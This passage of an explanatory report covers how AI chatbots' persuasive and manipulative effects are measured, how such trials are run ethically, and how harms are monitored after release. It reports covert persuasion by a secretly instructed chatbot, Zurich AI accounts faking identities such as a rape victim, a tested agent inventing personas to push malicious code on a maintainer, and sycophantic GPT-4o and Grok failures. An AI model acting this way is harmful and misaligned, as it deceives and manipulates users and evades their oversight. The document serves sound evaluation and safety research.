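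The calculation assumes that the secret instruction could change opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its side, which may not be quite true. When the chatbot argued against basic income, it often described the policy's benefits first, and some of these replies may not have counted as taking a side. If the uncounted replies also moved people in the intended direction, the effect on those reached was below 0.07, and if they backfired, it was higher. The calculation also assumes that the instruction didn't prevent anyone from having a conversation in which the chatbot argued the relevant side. This is safe because the ordinary chatbot argued that side to fewer than 1% of its users.

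Even among the people it reached, the covert chatbot had about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Low exposure explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and something else explains a factor of about five. This bears on Simon and Tadepalli's argument that persuasive AI does little because few people listen. Multiplying the open conversation's 0.36 SD by the 51% of people reached would have predicted an average effect of 0.18 SD, five times too high.

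The messages themselves were probably too slight. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared while the person was thinking about something else. Timing may also explain some of the difference in effect, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. But these people selected themselves by what they talked about, so the comparison is only suggestive.

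An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main reason the persuasion was weak. During the four weeks of familiarisation, the team paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. The team secretly instructed it to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, while the others got a balanced account. The covert argument moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, of which 0.10 SD remained after three weeks and little after nine. The test covered a different subject, used a different comparison group and wasn't registered in advance, but covert persuasion had several times the effect when people were discussing the subject itself.

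The team also checked whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They replayed each person's conversations from before the eight weeks through the covert chatbot to predict how often it would find opportunities to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. The effect was no larger in the group that had more persuasive conversations.

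That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, each would have added about 0.03 SD, and the two groups should have differed by only about that much. The study could not have reliably detected such a small difference, so it rules out a steep rise with exposure but not a steady one.

### How many people a field trial needs

Small effects need large trials. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual level of significance, it becomes:

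people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. The open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD takes about 120 people per group to detect, and the covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD takes about 13,600.

Researchers can cut these numbers by asking for people's opinions before the trial as well. Most of the differences between people at the end of a trial were there at the start, and subtracting what the first answers predict makes a small change easier to see. If the answers before and after have a correlation of *ρ*, the number needed falls to:

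people per group ≈ (15.7 ÷ *d*²) × (1 − *ρ*²)

| Effect to detect | No earlier answers | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.7 | *ρ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one open conversation) | 120 | 90 | 60 | 23 |
| 0.17 SD (covert, on the subject under discussion) | 540 | 410 | 280 | 100 |
| 0.034 SD (covert, in ordinary use) | 13,600 | 10,200 | 6,900 | 2,600 |

In 20 medical trials that Walters and colleagues reviewed, the average correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.5, so adjusting for the earlier scores reduces the number of participants needed by a quarter. Political opinions can be more stable than pain or fatigue, and Velez and colleagues had asked each person about basic income up to six times before the eight weeks began. With 1,154 people in one group and 1,412 in the other, an unadjusted comparison would have had a standard error of almost 0.04 SD. Their adjusted standard error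 was 0.018 SD, which an unadjusted trial would have needed four or five times as many people to match. They still had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found, using the usual two-sided test.

This means the worked protocol described earlier sets far too loose a limit for its long trial of ordinary use. It allows a new model to be up to 0.2 SD more persuasive than the current one, a limit better suited to a paid conversation. The covert chatbot would have passed easily, since the top of its interval was 0.069 SD, even though its makers had told it to manipulate people. A limit of 0.03 SD would have stopped it, but a developer would then need about 17,400 people per group to show that a harmless model stays below the limit, or roughly 4,000 if it questioned them repeatedly beforehand.

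A developer could get more information from the same number of people by testing in two parts. The first would use only transcripts to measure how often the model tries to persuade anyone in ordinary use. The second would measure the effect of that kind of attempt in a shorter trial. The attempts in the trial would have to resemble those in the transcripts because, as the calculation above shows, the effect of a long argument is a poor estimate of the effect of a passing remark.

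### What one restrained persuader leaves open

Basic income was an easy subject for persuasion in one respect, because people don't hold firm views on it. Covert hints would probably do even less on abortion or immigration. But the result is weak evidence about decisions that users bring to a chatbot themselves. If someone asks an investment chatbot where to put £10,000, it doesn't have to steer the conversation towards the fund it is meant to sell. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, or about three of the roughly 64 conversations per person over the eight weeks.

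The covert chatbot was also far more restrained than a determined company might be. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and the researchers had another model delete closing paragraphs in which the subject seemed forced. They neither trained the chatbot to persuade nor fed it slanted sources through web search. Participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, and they had used the chatbot for only four weeks. But a bolder chatbot would be easier to catch. When the researchers generated more forceful replies to 437 of the participants' messages, a model trained to predict which replies people like scored them 0.41 SD lower than the subtle ones.

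A small average can also hide serious harm. An effect of 0.034 SD could mean that everyone moved by a trivial amount, or that 1.7% of people moved by two full standard deviations and the rest didn't move at all:

0.017 × 2 + 0.983 × 0 = 0.034

That 1.7% would be about 20 of the people in the covert group who finished the trial, and 1.7 million of every 100 million users. Velez and colleagues found larger effects among the people who had used the platform most before the trial, and among those who trusted it (0.060 SD against 0.021). But the difference by trust, like most of the subgroup differences, could easily be due to chance. With effects this small, a trial would need many more people to show that one kind of user is at greater risk than another.

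Researchers who worry about a small number of vulnerable people should therefore measure more than the average effect. They could count how many people in each group changed their minds drastically, or recruit additional heavy users to have enough to study separately. In a trial of a financial chatbot, they could count the people who lost more than a month's income.

### Whether influence grows with use

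Someone who has consulted a chatbot for a year may take its advice more readily than a volunteer who started using it ten minutes ago. If so, short trials underestimate its influence on regular users. Personalisation could add to that influence, because a chatbot that stores information about a user can tailor its arguments to that person.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested both ideas on relationship advice. They had people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days, about topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship. For one group, the chatbot started afresh every day. For another, it had a summary of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and character. The team analysed data from the 992 people who finished.

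People felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful. They also became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made no difference to how close they felt. At the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were about 0.35 to 0.4 SD less willing to take its advice than people with the plain one, perhaps because they found it presumptuous. The gap then narrowed, especially for the group with questionnaire profiles.

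Habit seems to matter more than personal data, which is consistent with the tiny effect of personalisation on political persuasion that Hackenburg's team found. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we can't tell how the ratings would have changed without one. About a tenth of the participants dropped out, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been the most likely to leave. The chatbot also wasn't trying to persuade anyone of anything in particular.

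Growing closeness doesn't necessarily make people easier to persuade. In the basic income trial, trust rose before the eight weeks began, but the weekly surveys showed no growing effect afterwards. In Kirk's month-long trial, people enjoyed the chatbot less as time went on. Influence may still build up over years, or only in people who come to depend on the chatbot, but no trial has run long enough to find out.

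Another result from the relationship study deserves a longer trial. After five days, people with the plain chatbot or the one with a memory felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had at the start. People whose chatbot used the questionnaire showed no such drop for friends and experts. If the change lasted, people would bring the chatbot questions that they used to take to a friend. This would increase their exposure to the chatbot, and an eight-week average of opinions would not measure that increase.

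### Results that would change minds

Someone who thinks that laboratory trials exaggerate the danger should reconsider if a covert persuader in ordinary use achieved, say, half the effect of an open conversation, or 0.18 SD. The best test would use a subject that people already bring to chatbots, such as savings or health, with invented products so that nobody loses real money. It could detect an effect that large with about 480 people per group, even without earlier answers from participants. The same person should be just as worried if most users were unmoved but a few made drastic and harmful changes, even if the average effect were small.

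The case for relying on laboratory trials would be weaker if models trained to persuade also had little effect in ordinary use. To test this, researchers would have to train a model to persuade, let it raise its topic more often, and test it on several topics for at least as long as Velez and colleagues did. If the average effect stayed below 0.05 SD for every topic, a large effect from a paid ten-minute conversation would be a poor reason to hold back a release. The test would need about 6,300 people per group for each topic, or around 1,500 if participants were questioned repeatedly beforehand. A small average effect still wouldn't rule out rare harms.

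## Whether such trials can be run ethically

A trial of a model trained to sway people's decisions about savings or health would settle more than the basic income trial did, but would be harder to justify. Researchers can't ethically inflict serious harm to find out whether a chatbot can cause it. Akbulut and colleagues say it is indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so their participants risked only a £1 bonus. Costello and colleagues asked for imaginary social media posts because they could not ethically get people to publish conspiracy theories.

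These mild stand-ins can make a system look more or less dangerous than it is. If people guard their savings more carefully than a bonus, the trial exaggerates the danger. A trial with an invented debt also won't show whether a chatbot can wear down someone who is frightened about a real one.

### Volunteers who gain nothing

Doctors who randomly assign patients to treatments usually rely on *equipoise*, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the relevant uncertainty is among experts as a group, so a doctor with a hunch can still take part if her colleagues disagree. As far as anyone knows, patients in such a trial lose nothing by leaving the choice to chance.

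A trial of a chatbot instructed to manipulate people is hard to reconcile with equipoise, because nobody thinks that savers who talk to it might end up better off than savers who read printed cards. The researchers are unsure only how much worse off they will be. Equipoise can hold when a developer compares a new model with the one already on sale, since nobody knows which manipulates people more. The difficulty is with versions that a developer deliberately strengthens to test what a fraudster could do.

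Medical trials don't always require equipoise, and some mainly benefit people other than the participants. Healthy volunteers in phase I trials take a drug for an illness they don't have. In a *human challenge trial*, researchers deliberately infect volunteers. A team in London did this with the coronavirus in 2021, in people aged 18 to 29.

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) applies the standards for challenge trials to research that exposes people to bots or false claims. Under these standards, researchers must show that the knowledge is worth the risk and that no safer method would provide it. They should use the lowest dose that will work, watch the volunteers closely, let them leave at any time and protect people outside the study.

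Even slight exposure to misinformation can affect what people believe. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which a survey with 18 questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3%, although nobody had argued for the theories. The effect mostly disappeared when the survey included another explanation beside each theory. Researchers could easily add such explanations to the questionnaires in a persuasion trial.

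If nobody runs the trial, a company may release the model anyway to millions of people, without asking for their consent or monitoring them for harm. That is a good reason to accept some risk to a few thousand volunteers. But the company could also hold the model back, so it can't justify a dangerous trial by treating the release as inevitable.

### Agreeing to be misled

A volunteer in a human challenge trial can know exactly which virus she will get, because knowing doesn't protect her. But a saver who knows that the chatbot will invent a deadline will probably ignore it. Researchers therefore hide some information from participants, though they differ in how much.

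In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people talked to an AI with a secret incentive about a fictional everyday problem. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) studied a chatbot that imitated a human companion and changed its conversational strategy without telling the user. The table compares these two studies with three described earlier.

| Study | What people knew at the start | What the researchers hid |
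|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | They would talk to an AI, and some information might be inaccurate | The instruction to argue for or against their theory |
| Liu and colleagues | Their quiz partner might be unhelpful | Whether the partner was human, and which answers were right |
| Velez and colleagues | They might meet persuasive material | The instruction about basic income |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | They would talk to an AI, and the consent form left out some details | The AI's incentive |
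| *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* | The chatbot imitated human behaviour | Its strategies |

Ethicists call it *authorised deception* when participants in a psychology study agree in advance that the researchers will mislead them about something. Patients in a blinded drug trial accept something similar.

Warning participants that the AI may try to manipulate them makes everyone a little more suspicious, including people whose chatbot is honest, which probably makes the model look safer than it is. Researchers could estimate the size of this error on a trivial topic, such as the colour of an imaginary flag. They would randomly give half the participants this plain warning and the other half a vaguer one, then compare how much each group's opinions changed.

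Consent also affects whether the trial wrongs anyone. If every manipulative attempt is a process harm, using an invented supplement protects participants' health and money but not their right to make up their own minds. Consent gives that right some protection, since someone who has agreed to let a chatbot try to trick her is rather like a person who buys a ticket to a magic show. A vague consent form protects her less than a plain one.

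In *debriefing*, researchers explain the deception afterwards to try to repair any remaining harm. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, written text and a compulsory quiz that checked whether people had understood. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, the researchers revealed the chatbot's strategies in stages and let people withdraw their data. Liu's team told people who their quiz partner had been and gave them the right answers, except to questions about future events.

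A participant may understand that she was misled, and show it on a quiz, but still believe what she heard. Researchers therefore need to measure the belief again after correcting it. When Costello and colleagues did this, they found that their correction had lowered the belief below its starting level, but they may have missed effects on other beliefs. Their exploratory analysis found that a chatbot promoting one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others it had never mentioned, and the correction addressed only the false claims in the conversation. People who quit halfway may be the most upset, and they will miss a debriefing that comes at the end, so researchers should send it to them.

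### The Zurich experiment

University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without asking its members for consent. The forum has almost four million members, who award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

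The researchers describe their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For a randomly chosen share of posts, a language model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Other models wrote 16 possible replies, a judge model picked one, and an account posted it after a random delay of around 15 minutes. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for ordinary users. The researchers excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts from the analysis because the posts had since been deleted, which may have distorted these rates.

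Many of the comments misrepresented who was writing. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments that became public and found that the AI claimed a personal identity or experience in 43% of them. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

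According to Swissinfo, a Zurich researcher presented the plan to an ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, and it was the only one with AI bots. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice wasn't legally binding, and the researchers did not follow it, as Retraction Watch reported. The forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, told users in *META* (2025) that the researchers had also switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The researchers nevertheless say in their draft that the committee approved the study.

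The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its reply, and informed users on 26 April. By then the university had formally warned the lead researcher, but it had also called the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before future experiments.

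The researchers argued that people came to the forum asking for opposing arguments, that a team member had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. US federal rules, which don't bind a Swiss university, provide a useful test of this defence. As Sen and colleagues explain, a board may waive consent only if:

- the study involves minimal risk;
- the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare;
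- the researchers could not practicably do the study without it;
- people receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

It seems doubtful that the first two conditions were met. Users had invited arguments, but they hadn't agreed to have strangers profile them or tell them made-up stories of being raped. The human check is little reassurance, because it let those comments through.

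The researchers have a better case on the third condition. Velez and colleagues later showed that covert persuasion can run for eight weeks with people's consent, but their volunteers knew they were in a study. A trial with consent can't show how people react when they suspect nothing. This limitation doesn't justify the Zurich method, but ethical trials will leave a gap in the evidence. On the fourth condition, users had to see the moderators' post to find out about the experiment, and researchers have no reliable way to reach people who have left a forum.

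The experiment may also have harmed people who never read an AI comment. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to humans. Getting consent from individuals doesn't address a loss of trust across a whole forum. Sen and colleagues suggest asking moderators or the platform for permission when researchers can't ask each person. The Zurich researchers could have done this, but the moderators say they would have refused.

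Covert research on a platform can also break its terms of service, privacy law or the EU's AI Act, and *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) argues that existing oversight is poorly suited to such experiments. Researchers can instead use a separate discussion platform, like the one described in *Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025), where people can consent before they interact with AI accounts. They can also test models without live users, as OpenAI did with a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. Both methods give up some realism to avoid deceiving people who haven't consented.

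Tests can also reach people outside them by accident. In July 2026 an AI agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute invented online identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in a test, rejected the code, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

### People whom trials leave out

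Challenge trials usually exclude children, pregnant women and people who are already ill. Sen and colleagues suggest that misinformation studies should also screen out people who are known to be susceptible, for example because their jobs are insecure. Excluding them protects them during the trial, but it also means that the participants are less susceptible than the people who will use the product.

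For example, suppose that 5% of a chatbot's users are children or people in crisis. It seriously harms 10% of them and 1% of everyone else. A trial that excludes the vulnerable users reports a risk of 1%, but the true average is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

About a third of all the harm falls on people the trial left out. Screening is also imperfect, because someone who needs the money may hide a recent breakdown to take part. Sen and colleagues warn against payments high enough to encourage this.

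Developers can get some evidence without exposing vulnerable people to manipulation. The safest method is to have the model talk to simulated teenagers or simulated people in crisis, as Luthra did with simulated users who had delusions. Clinicians can then read the transcripts, which show how the model behaves but only suggest how a real child would react.

Researchers can also look for a trend among adults and extrapolate from it. Across Costello's four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. If a chatbot's effect rises steeply with loneliness among healthy adults, a developer should expect a larger effect on people lonelier than anyone in the trial. Drug regulators sometimes extrapolate similarly from adults to children when the illness and the response to treatment are alike. Extrapolation is risky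 for persuasion because a 13-year-old differs from a trusting adult in many ways besides trust.

A trial can include vulnerable people if it reduces their exposure to a possible harm. Researchers can't assign people to start smoking, but they have assigned smokers to get help quitting and then compared their health with that of other smokers. Teenagers who already use a companion chatbot could likewise be split at random between the usual version and one that discourages long sessions, with their parents' permission and their own agreement. Nobody would face more risk than before. If the teenagers with the safer version became less lonely, that would be evidence that the usual version had been doing harm. This kind of trial could not test a new model that no teenager has used yet.

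### When to halt a trial

An ethics committee reviews a trial's plan before anyone takes part. Three bodies, at Oxford, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. A survey that ends within an hour may need little further oversight, but in a trial lasting weeks, someone has to monitor the results as they arrive.

Drug trials give this job to an independent *data monitoring board* of doctors, statisticians and other experts who don't work for the company. The board can see which group is doing worse while the researchers remain blinded. In CAST, such a board recommended stopping the two drugs that were killing patients.

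The more often a board checks the results, the more likely it is to see a difference that is due to chance. If two chatbots are equally safe, a single check at the usual significance level has a 5% chance of showing a difference, but four checks spread over a trial have about a 13% chance of showing one at least once. A *sequential stopping boundary* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

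Suppose a developer plans to give 2,000 people its new chatbot and 2,000 its current one, and the board checks after every 500 people per group. It counts participants who suffer serious distress lasting more than a day. At each check it calculates:

*z* = (rate with new chatbot − rate with current chatbot) ÷ √[2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

Here *p* is the rate in both groups combined and *n* is the number of people in each group. With a single check, a limit of 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. Keeping the total chance at 5% over four checks requires a limit of 2.36 at each one, known as a Pocock boundary.

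| People per group | Distressed, current chatbot | Distressed, new chatbot | *z* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 18 | 1.53 | Continue |
| 1,000 | 20 | 37 | 2.28 | Continue |
| 1,500 | 31 | 57 | 2.81 | Stop |

The board stops the trial before the last 500 people in each group take part. At the rates seen so far, about 19 of the 500 assigned to the new chatbot would have suffered serious distress, compared with about 10 of the 500 assigned to the current one, so stopping spares roughly nine people that distress.

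The choice of limit is partly moral. If the board had accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm, the limit would have fallen to 2.07 and the trial would have stopped at the second check. A false alarm wastes the developer's time and money, but a delay harms participants, so a board has good reason to choose a lower limit for harm than for benefit.

No boundary works for very rare and serious events. If one participant attempts suicide after a conversation, the board should read the transcript that day, whatever *z* is. Velez and colleagues built a system that instantly alerted their team to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that they could respond. In a company's trial, those alerts should also go to people outside the company, because a developer with a release date approaching has an obvious reason to let the trial continue. Independent academics chair Google DeepMind's ethics committee, but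 it is still an internal body.

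## Adverse event reporting and surveillance after release

A monitoring board can watch a few thousand volunteers for a few weeks. Rarer or slower harms will usually appear only after release, when the chatbot has millions of users and no control group. Drug regulators have several ways of finding such harms, but most of them work less well for persuasion, even though a conversation, unlike a pill, leaves a written record.

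### How doctors find harms after approval

The oldest method is the *spontaneous report*. A doctor, patient or company that suspects a drug of causing harm sends a short description to the regulator, through MedWatch in the United States or the Yellow Card scheme in Britain. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction, not proof that the drug caused the reaction.

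Adverse event reports work best when the harm is rare and strange. In 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* about severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. The defects were so unusual that a few cases were enough to prompt concern. But most adverse reactions go unreported. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

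Investigators then have to judge whether the drug caused the reaction. If a patient's rash fades when she stops an antibiotic (*dechallenge*) and returns when she restarts it (*rechallenge*), the antibiotic is probably the cause. They also consider the timing and other possible causes. The Naranjo scale, a ten-question checklist from 1981, scores the likelihood that the drug was responsible from "doubtful" to "definite". Rechallenge evidence is rare for dangerous reactions because doctors seldom restart the drug, and dechallenge is of little use when the harm is irreversible, as with a heart attack.

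In *active surveillance*, researchers search the health records of people who took a drug, without waiting for anyone to complain, and compare them with the records of similar people who took something else. The records include patients who never suspected the drug of harming them, and they also show how many people took it.

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in May 1999. In a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, 20 of those on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, but the trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether this was true. In 2004 a trial of 2,586 people compared Vioxx with a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug that September.

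Individual doctors could hardly have noticed this. The difference was about one extra event for every 140 patient-years, so a doctor with 20 patients on Vioxx would see one extra event about every seven years. She would also see heart attacks that had nothing to do with the drug, because many people with arthritis are old.

David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues studied the health records of 1.4 million members of the Californian health system Kaiser Permanente, and found that serious heart disease was about 1.6 times as likely on Vioxx as on a rival drug, Celebrex. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a permanent system of active surveillance, which became Sentinel. Insurers and hospitals keep their own records, run the FDA's queries on them and send back the totals.

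### Counting complaints

Suppose a regulator that collects complaints about chatbots receives 30 saying that one of them, Bright, pressured a user into a financial decision. Bright may do this unusually often, or it may just attract many complaints of every kind. Drug regulators use the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) to separate these possibilities. Britain uses it for Yellow Card reports, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*.

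| | Financial pressure | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 120 | *d* = 11,880 | 12,000 |

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = (30 / 1,000) / (120 / 12,000) = 3.0

Financial pressure makes up 3% of the complaints about Bright and 1% of the complaints about other chatbots. The 95% interval is:

exp{ln 3.0 ± 1.96 × √[1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)]} = 2.0 to 4.5

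*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives a common set of thresholds for a safety signal: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, an interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic (how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. Bright's chi-squared statistic is 32, so it meets all four thresholds and somebody should investigate.

The ratio can change for reasons unrelated to financial pressure. If 500 of the other complaints concerned a billing fault and Bright's developer fixed it, the ratio would double to 6.0 even though the chatbot was no pushier. The ratio can also obscure the faults of a chatbot that does badly at everything. If Bright drew ten times as many complaints of both kinds, the ratio would still be 3.0. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma*, which uses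 a closely related ratio, therefore treats its results as hypotheses and does not infer absolute risks or causes from them.

To get a rate, the regulator needs to know how many people used Bright and what share of those harmed sent a report:

rate of harm = reports ÷ (share of cases reported × number of users)

If Bright has two million users and 1% of cases lead to a report, the 30 reports represent 3,000 cases, or 1.5 per 1,000 users. If 10% of cases lead to a report, they represent 300 cases, or 0.15 per 1,000 users. If the number of users is unknown, the 30 reports are consistent with almost any rate.

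Complaints can also rise because more people are using a system. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Complaints could have risen by 80% in those ten months without any change in the chatbot. Dividing complaints by the number of users gives only a crude rate for financial pressure, since most users may never have asked about money.

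### People who don't know what happened to them

Manipulation by a chatbot is harder to notice than a rash, because the person may think she made up her own mind. In the eight-week trial of covert persuasion described earlier, people with the covert chatbot were only slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them. Complaints will therefore overrepresent clumsy attempts, and they could fall if a chatbot became more skilled at manipulation.

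*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found that some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But people with such regrets have little reason to return to tell the chatbot.

Dechallenge, which means stopping the exposure to see whether the effect fades, is of limited use here. If a woman's mood lifts within two weeks of quitting a companion app, the app may have been lowering it, but she may also have quit during a bad month that then passed. Some effects can also persist after the exposure ends. A person may keep a belief that a conversation produced, or leave money in the wrong fund. Rechallenge, which means repeating the exposure, would require manipulating the person again, and they would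 now be on their guard.

Investigators can, however, rechallenge the model by resending her messages to the same version several hundred times and counting how often it repeats the manipulative reply. This shows whether the reply is rare or common, but not whether it changed her mind.

Lawsuits provide some of the most detailed individual cases, because families and lawyers can read the transcripts. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed that November, four over suicides and three over delusions and other psychological harm. In January 2026 Character.AI and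 Google agreed to settle a mother's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused it.

These are allegations, and lawyers choose the worst cases, so the cases can't show how common such harm is. Causation is hard to establish for the same reason as with Vioxx. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people. Some of them will die whatever the chatbot writes, and some who die might have lived if it had answered differently. A transcript can show that the chatbot behaved badly, but estimating how many deaths it caused would require a comparison between groups.

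### Two failures that users noticed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints, some about the model supporting outright delusions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

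OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results looked good in both its automated tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because the users liked the model.

An A/B test is in effect a randomised trial, and this one had a poor endpoint. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. A model trained to earn good ratings will tend to do well in a test that measures them. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy in future, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and announce even subtle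 updates.

Grok's "white genocide" episode the following month began with a change to its instructions and lasted a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes the developer, xAI, as saying that an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February and was now publishing its system prompts.

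Outsiders could then see when xAI changed its instructions, but that didn't prevent the next failure. In July, after xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company removed the instruction, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Outsiders also can't learn about retraining from a published prompt, and it was retraining that went wrong in the GPT-4o update.

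OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update after four days, whereas Merck sold Vioxx for more than five years. Users noticed the faults in GPT-4o and Grok quickly because they were visible in the replies, and Grok's replies were public. These users were detecting process harm, meaning harm in how the chatbots behaved. Nobody appears to have counted outcomes, such as how many people quit a job or stopped a medicine on the advice of that version of GPT-4o. A subtler change, such as a small preference for one fund in private conversations about savings, could go unnoticed for much longer.

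### What developers can see in their logs

Developers hold records of nearly every conversation, so they can look for harm that nobody reports. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer calculated that the second figure amounts to 560,000 people a week.

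Both numbers depend heavily on the detector, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it will flag 630 of the 700 who have those signs and about 10,000 who don't, so only about 6% of the people it flags will have them. Human judgement is also uncertain, since clinicians rating the chatbot's replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

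Sharma and colleagues looked more directly for influence on what people believe and do. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and did not see the raw conversations themselves. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, as when Claude agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy. In 0.048% they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. They consider this a lower bound, because people may act later or never notice.

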